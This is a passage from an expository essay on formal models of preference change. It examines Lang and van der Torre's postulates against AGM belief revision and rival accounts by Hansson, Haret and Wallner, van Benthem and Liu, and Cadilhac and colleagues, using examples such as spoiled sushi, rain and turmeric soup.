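P7 is a special case of P6, although Lang and van der Torre call the two incomparable. If the agent believes neither β nor ¬β, the most normal β-worlds and the most normal ¬β-worlds are all among the most normal worlds overall. The agent believes α, so α is true in all of them, and P6's condition holds. P7 is still useful because it requires less of the revision function. Top-stability is enough, so even lexicographic and drastic revision satisfy P7.

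### News the agent had not ruled out

P8: ¬N(¬α|β) ∧ ¬N(¬α|¬β) ∧ Pβ → [\*α]Pβ

Here α only has to be true in at least one of the most normal β-worlds and at least one of the most normal ¬β-worlds, so the agent need not believe α. Under the LTW reading, P8 holds only for the strong lifting. It holds there because if every β-world in the comparison is better than every ¬β-world, this remains true when some worlds on either side are removed.

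The printed result assumes only positive and negative uniformity. These conditions don't constrain how α-worlds move relative to ¬α-worlds, so they allow a previously less normal ¬α-world to become more normal than the α-worlds that should stay in the comparison. The proof needs positive uniformity, weak responsiveness and CR3, but not negative uniformity.

For the optimistic and pessimistic liftings, Lang and van der Torre give a counterexample. Let p now stand for "the person goes for a walk" and q for "it rains":

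pq ~N p¬q >N ¬pq ~N ¬p¬q

p¬q >P ¬pq >P pq >P ¬p¬q

The person expects to go for a walk and has no idea whether it will rain. From best to worst, they rank the outcomes as a dry walk, a rainy day indoors, a wet walk and a dry day indoors. An optimist prefers to walk because a dry walk is the best outcome, and a pessimist prefers to walk because staying in risks the worst one. Then they learn that rain is forecast. If rain becomes strictly more normal than dry weather, both among the worlds where they walk and among those where they stay in, the optimist and the pessimist each compare a wet walk with a rainy day indoors and prefer to stay in.

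Lang and van der Torre say that any "reasonable" revision operator has this effect. Natural revision is an exception for the pessimist. It moves only the wet walk to the top and leaves the two indoor worlds tied, so the pessimist still worries about wasting a dry day and still wants to walk.

Deciding to stay in because of the rain is a sensible change of mind, since the earlier preference depended on not knowing the weather. P8 is therefore hard to defend as a requirement on every rational agent, and the optimistic and pessimistic liftings are not defective for violating it here.

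With the corrections included, these combinations are sufficient:

| Postulate | LTW reading | Boutilier reading |
|---|---|---|
| P1, P2 | any lifting; positive and negative uniformity | fail if acceptance holds |
| P3 | strong or optimistic; positive uniformity, weak responsiveness, CR3 | strong or optimistic; acceptance, positive uniformity |
| P4, corrected | strong or pessimistic; positive uniformity, weak responsiveness, CR3 | strong or pessimistic; acceptance, positive uniformity |
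| P5 | any lifting; stability | any lifting; top-stability |
| P6 | any lifting; positive uniformity, CR3 | any lifting; top-stability |
| P7 | any lifting; top-stability | any lifting; top-stability |
| P8 | strong; positive uniformity, weak responsiveness, CR3 | strong; acceptance, positive uniformity |

The table covers only unconditional preferences. Lang and van der Torre say that the postulates extend straightforwardly to conditional preferences, but the sufficient conditions may change. For example, top-stability protects only the most normal worlds overall, but a preference given γ depends on the most normal γ-worlds, which may be less normal.

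### How this differs from AGM

AGM's vacuity postulate protects all the agent's old beliefs when it learns something it did not disbelieve. *Belief Revision in a Nutshell* (2024) puts it in symbols:

If ¬α ∉ K, then K + α ⊆ K \* α

The matching claim for preferences, ¬N¬α ∧ Pβ → [\*α]Pβ, is false in general. A belief is true in all of the most normal worlds. Learning something the agent had not ruled out can remove some of these worlds but adds none, so the belief still holds in those that remain. A strong preference also depends on all the worlds involved, so it survives in the same way as long as some β-worlds and some ¬β-worlds remain. But new information can remove the sufficiently good β-world that an optimistic preference depends on, or the sufficiently bad ¬β-world that a pessimistic one depends on.

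The LTW reading adds a difficulty, because the worlds on one side of the comparison may not be among the most normal overall. When payroll confirmed the pay, the employee kept all their unconditional beliefs, as AGM requires. But they lost the conditional belief that they would not be paid if they stayed at home, and their preference for working depended on it. AGM's vacuity postulate does not guarantee that such conditional beliefs survive.

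### The missing representation theorem

There are also *representation theorems* for AGM, such as Grove's theorem about rankings of worlds. In a representation theorem, an operation satisfies a list of postulates exactly when it can be constructed in a certain way. Lang and van der Torre prove only one direction, that certain conditions are enough for each postulate. Representation theorems are a long-term goal for them, and they expect the proofs to be difficult because so many parameters can vary.

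P1 to P8 could not characterise reasonable preference change without further postulates, because they only require preferences to survive, never to change. A revision function that always returns the old ordering, whatever the news, satisfies all eight under every lifting and both readings. With such a function, the diner would hear that the fish was old and still want the sushi. Acceptance rules this function out, but it is a condition on beliefs and is not among the eight.

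The Boutilier reading poses another obstacle to a representation theorem, because an agent with a single most normal world has no unconditional preferences. Two such agents could have entirely different beliefs, and postulates about their unconditional preferences alone could not distinguish them. The theorem would have to use conditional preferences or include postulates about beliefs.

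## Other accounts of preference change and their objections

Lang and van der Torre hoped for a representation theorem, and one exists for a different kind of change, in which an agent revises its preferences to accommodate a new preference instead of a new fact. Research on this kind of change is older than their paper and covers changes of taste, as in the mustard example.

### Preferences revised by new preferences

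Sven Ove Hansson, who supplied the mustard example, distinguished four kinds of preference change in 1995. In *revision*, an agent acquires a preference, such as "brand B is better than brand A", and in *contraction* it stops holding one. *Addition* brings a new alternative into consideration, and *subtraction* removes one. In *Preference Change*, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015) compare Hansson's method to AGM because the agent gives up as few old preferences as consistency allows.

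Hansson's revision handles the mustard example directly, whereas Lang and van der Torre's model never changes the preference ordering. Their model also has no counterpart to Hansson's addition, because its set of worlds is fixed. But Hansson's model contains no beliefs, as Cadilhac and colleagues object, so it can't derive the diner's refusal of the sushi from the news about the fish. Someone has to supply "not eating is better than eating" as the input.

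In 2009, Till Grüne-Yanoff and Hansson argued that the framework of belief change carries over to preferences only with modifications. The input to an AGM revision is a sentence, but a change in taste may be caused by an experience. They therefore distinguish non-linguistic primary inputs from linguistic secondary inputs. In the mustard example, the primary input would be growing tired of brand A, and the secondary input would be the sentence "B is better than A". They also want the input to include information about priorities, since a new preference alone may not determine which old ones to give up.

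An example from Haret and Wallner, in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences* (2022), shows why priorities matter. A streaming service believes that a user likes an arthouse film better than a biopic, and the biopic better than a comedy. The user then says that they like the comedy better than the arthouse film. Simply adding this would create a circle, so the service must drop something. It has two reasonable options:

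comedy > arthouse > biopic

biopic > comedy > arthouse

The first keeps the old preference for the arthouse film over the biopic, and the second keeps the old preference for the biopic over the comedy. Haret and Wallner use a ranking of the old comparisons to choose between the two. The service starts with the new preference and every old comparison that is not part of a circle with it. It then goes through the comparisons between neighbours in the old order, from the most strongly held to the least, and adds each one that doesn't create a circle.

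Haret and Wallner prove that a revision operation satisfies four postulates exactly when some ranking of the neighbouring comparisons produces it in this way. One postulate requires the service to build the new order only from the user's statement and the old comparisons. That postulate rules out the order comedy > biopic > arthouse, which would needlessly reverse the whole list.

The theorem is possible partly because the model leaves out so much. In their earlier paper, *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, Haret and Wallner (2021) explain that they deliberately ignore where the new preference comes from and study only how to resolve the conflict. Their postulates therefore don't have to mention beliefs, liftings or readings.

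If a procedure ignores the source of a preference change, it can fail to restore the original order when the reason for the change disappears. Suppose the service has moved to comedy > arthouse > biopic, and the user then says that the remark was a slip and that they prefer the arthouse film to the comedy. Haret and Wallner's procedure gives arthouse > comedy > biopic, which is not the original order. The other option doesn't restore it either. In the sushi example, by contrast, the diner's original preference returns when the waiter takes the news back.

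In *A possibility theory-based approach to desire change*, Dubois, Lorini and Prade say that the diner's desire for sushi stays the same and only the intention to eat it changes. Their disagreement with Lang and van der Torre is partly about words, since Lang and van der Torre also keep the diner's liking for fresh sushi fixed. The word "intention" fits the diner, who has to decide what to do, better than it fits the traveller, who can wish for a ticket to Rome without planning to get one.

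Dubois and colleagues then study how a new desire changes old ones. Someone who desires "coffee or tea", in their sense, would be satisfied with coffee and also with tea, so each additional desire increases the number of satisfactory worlds. If an agent desired both φ and ¬φ, every world would be satisfactory, so the agent must give something up to avoid this. Their method can make the agent give up too much. If someone strongly desires sushi and weakly desires dessert, and then acquires a stronger desire not to have sushi, they lose the desire for dessert too. This resembles the drowning effect in the simpler logics of conditional desire.

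### Commands, suggestions and priorities

Some inputs change what an agent prefers without giving it any information about the options. In *Deontic Logic and Preference Change*, van Benthem and Liu mention both learning a new fact and accepting a new law as possible triggers. Their 2007 work treats a suggestion as an operation on the ranking of worlds, and van Benthem describes this operation in detail in *For Better or for Worse* (2008).

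When an agent accepts the suggestion φ, it deletes every judgement that a ¬φ-world is at least as good as a φ-world. If a friend suggests a trip and the agent was indifferent between going and staying at home, only the judgement that going is at least as good as staying remains, so the agent now prefers to go. If the agent strictly preferred to stay at home, no judgement comparing the two options remains, so they become incomparable. A suggestion can therefore produce preferences that Lang and van der Torre's model cannot represent, because the model requires a complete ranking. Van Benthem regards this as evidence against requiring completeness, not as a fault in the operation.

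Van Benthem and Liu's logic also has a complete set of axioms, which translate any statement about preferences after a suggestion into one about preferences before it. Let ◇ψ mean that some world at least as good as the current one is a ψ-world, and let [#φ] mean "after the suggestion φ". If ψ is a statement of fact, the main axiom amounts to:

[#φ]◇ψ ↔ (¬φ ∧ ◇ψ) ∨ (φ ∧ ◇(φ ∧ ψ))

A ¬φ-world keeps all its old comparisons with worlds at least as good as it. A φ-world keeps only those with other φ-worlds.

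The same logic can represent changes caused by news. In an example from Liu's thesis, a buyer is indifferent between a house near a park and one in town, then learns that a freeway will be built near the park and prefers the town house. Van Benthem shows that a modeller can use two worlds, one for each house, and treat the news as a suggestion to buy in town. The modeller can instead use four worlds, which also specify whether there is a freeway, and delete the two without one. Both methods give the same preference, and the four-world version also explains it. But deletion is permanent, so the buyer cannot return to indifference on hearing that the report was false. Lang and van der Torre's revision keeps the freeway-free worlds and only makes them less normal. Van Benthem notes that one can also combine preference logic with this gentler kind of belief revision.

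Liu and Dick de Jongh go a step further back and derive the ranking itself from a list of criteria in order of importance. To compare two options, the agent finds the first criterion on which they differ and prefers the option that meets it. This gives a natural account of Alice, the lottery winner looking for a flat. Her list changes from "cheap, good" to "good, cheap":

Before: cheap and good > cheap only > good only > neither

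After: cheap and good > good only > cheap only > neither

An agent can also add a criterion at the top, at the bottom or in between. Liu proves that putting φ at the top has the same effect on the ranking as the radical upgrade by φ, which moves all φ-worlds above all ¬φ-worlds.

The priority account explains the order of Alice's ranking, which Lang and van der Torre leave open. It can also supply the preference ordering in their model, because any complete ranking of finitely many worlds can be generated by some list of criteria. Changes in priorities would then alter the preference ordering, while news would alter the normality ordering. In *Preference, priorities and belief*, de Jongh and Liu study both sources of change.

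### Degrees of belief and value

In 2007, the philosopher Richard Bradley published an account of how degrees of belief and desire change. Haret and Wallner group it with Lang and van der Torre's work as a study of preference change prompted by belief change. The main advantage of using degrees is that a model can take account of unlikely outcomes with high stakes.

Here is an illustration that does not come from any of these authors. Let eating fresh sushi have a utility of 1, not eating a utility of 0, and eating bad sushi a utility of −5. The expected utility of eating depends on the chance that the fish is fresh:

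At 95%: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−5) = 0.70

At 80%: 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × (−5) = −0.20

The diner should eat if the fish has a 95% chance of being fresh but not if it has an 80% chance, because the break-even chance is five in six, or about 83%. But fresh fish is the normal case at both probabilities, so the normality ordering is the same. In Lang and van der Torre's model, the diner therefore compares only worlds where the fish is fresh and wants to eat in both cases.

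The preference ordering also omits how bad the bad sushi is. If its utility were −1, eating would be worth 0.60 at an 80% chance of freshness, so the diner should eat, although the order of the outcomes would be the same. A modeller could represent the risk by making fresh and old fish equally normal, but then the choice of lifting would determine whether the diner eats, regardless of the odds and the stakes.

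The preference logics of van Benthem and Liu share this limitation. Van Benthem acknowledges that nothing in them plays the role of expected value, and doesn't know how serious this is.

*Games with Communication* (Aucher, Maubert and colleagues, 2015) combines a plausibility ranking with numerical payoffs. In its first example, player A can go left and take $1, or go right and let player B choose between taking $100, which leaves A with nothing, and giving each player $99. A expects B to take the $100, so A goes left. If B promises to choose $99 each and A trusts the promise, A revises that belief and goes right.

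A considers only the strategies of B that seem most plausible and picks the reply with the best average payoff against them. If the diner did the same and found fresh and old fish equally plausible, the diner would refuse the sushi at a utility of −5 but eat it at −0.5, so the size of the loss would now matter. But if fresh fish were even slightly more plausible, the diner would ignore the danger, as in Lang and van der Torre's model. Aucher and colleagues mention a variant that also counts less plausible strategies, weighted by their plausibility. If those weights are probabilities, this is expected utility.

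Probabilistic models have difficulty reversing a belief held with certainty. If a diner becomes certain that the fish is old, the probability that it is fresh drops to zero, and ordinary Bayesian updating can never raise a probability from zero. The waiter's correction would then have no effect. Lang and van der Torre's ranking avoids this problem because it keeps the worlds the diner no longer believes in. A probabilistic model can avoid it by never making the diner fully certain.

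*Preference revision and Bayesian updating* (2026) connects the numerical approach with revision by minimal change. In its theory, an agent trusts some of its preferences more than others and uses the more trusted ones as anchors when an event occurs. If the anchors are the agent's conditional preferences and its preferences among acts whose outcome is the same whatever happens, the only admissible result agrees with Bayesian updating. If the agent instead protects certain unconditional preferences, the result can differ.

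This bears on Lang and van der Torre's decision to keep the preference ordering fixed. Their diner keeps the conditional preference against eating old fish and gives up the unconditional wish to eat. Another diner might keep the wish to eat and give up the preference against old fish. That looks like rationalisation in the sushi example, but anyone proposing a theory of preference change has to defend their assumption about which preference is kept.

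### Changes of taste and unforeseen options

Cadilhac and colleagues criticise the common assumption that preferences change only when beliefs do. In one of their examples, a smoker likes smoking but also wants a peaceful life, and believes her friends will nag her if she smokes. She decides that peace matters more and quits, but she still craves cigarettes. After some months the craving turns into an aversion, although she has learned nothing new.

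Lang and van der Torre's model can represent the craving. Let s stand for "she smokes" and p for "she has peace", and suppose her preference ordering is:

sp >P ¬sp >P s¬p >P ¬s¬p

She would most like to smoke in peace. But the most normal world where she smokes is s¬p, and the most normal world where she doesn't is ¬sp, so under the LTW reading she prefers not to smoke. Once she has an aversion to smoking, she likes ¬sp better than sp, and no revision of the normality ordering can produce this change.

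In their 2008 paper, Lang and van der Torre use the mustard example to set changes of taste apart as a separate kind, and they model only preference changes that follow from learning a fact. The ex-smoker therefore falls outside their model and does not refute it. Their broader claim is that inputs often affect preferences by way of beliefs, and cases like hers would count against it only if they were common enough. Cadilhac and colleagues also mention vegetarians who gradually lose their taste for bacon and children whose tastes mature, but nobody in this debate counts how often each kind of change happens.

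Agents sometimes foresee a change of taste and plan for it. Cadilhac and colleagues discuss two cases from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. Someone is eager to book a holiday tonight but has an even chance of finding it too expensive by morning. Someone else doesn't want to buy anything at a market, but the hawkers have an even chance of persuading them otherwise. It seems sensible to wait in the first case and to ignore the hawkers in the second, although both have the same decision tree. Cadilhac and colleagues distinguish the cases by adding a preference for acting on reason instead of impulse. Lang and van der Torre's model cannot represent the expected change of taste in either.

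Cadilhac and colleagues' own model uses CP-nets, diagrams that record which preferences depend on which conditions. When a new preference conflicts with old ones, the agent changes as few of the old ones as possible. If there is more than one way to do this, it gives up preferences that depend on other conditions before those that don't. The ex-smoker can replace her liking for cigarettes and keep her preference for peace.

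The model also covers preference changes caused by beliefs, but it stores the result as a new preference. For example, a shopper who prefers driving to taking the bus hears that the car parks are full. The shopper multiplies each option's value by its probability and, if the bus scores higher, normally replaces the old preference with a preference for the bus. If parking spaces then open up, the shopper has to revise again to restore the old preference. Lang and van der Torre's two rankings make this further revision unnecessary.

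The shopper's calculation also needs numbers that a CP-net does not provide. Suppose the shopper has a 90% chance of getting to the shops by bus and a 40% chance by car, and that getting there by bus is worth 1. If getting there by car is worth 2, the bus has the higher expected value, at 0.9 to 0.8. If it is worth 3, the car has the higher expected value, at 1.2 to 0.9. The CP-net is the same in both cases because it records only that the car is better. Cadilhac and colleagues accept that an agent may choose the values so that no revision is necessary.

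Their turmeric example is harder for Lang and van der Torre to answer. Someone who has never heard of turmeric prefers fish to soup. She then eats a delicious soup, asks what is in it and learns that it contains turmeric. She now prefers soup with turmeric to any fish dish, but still prefers fish to soup without it.

If a modeller included turmeric in the language from the start, the agent would rank turmeric soup before she had any idea what turmeric was, and the modeller would have to know in advance everything the agent might discover. Cadilhac and colleagues raise the second objection against Liu's models, and it applies equally to Lang and van der Torre's fixed list of propositions.

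The reply to the ex-smoker example doesn't work for the turmeric example, which involves more than a change of taste. The change begins when the agent learns something, and Lang and van der Torre set out to model changes triggered in this way. Cadilhac and colleagues themselves say that this is arguably preference revision triggered by belief change. But a revision function can only reorder existing worlds, and this agent needs new worlds.

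A repair would have to add worlds to both orderings. If all the old worlds are treated as worlds without turmeric, they can keep their order, and she still prefers fish to soup when there is no turmeric. Hansson's addition operation and Cadilhac and colleagues' larger CP-nets offer ways to extend the agent's preferences. Lang and van der Torre's model would also need a rule for how normal the new worlds are, and none of their eight postulates applies to a change in the set of worlds.
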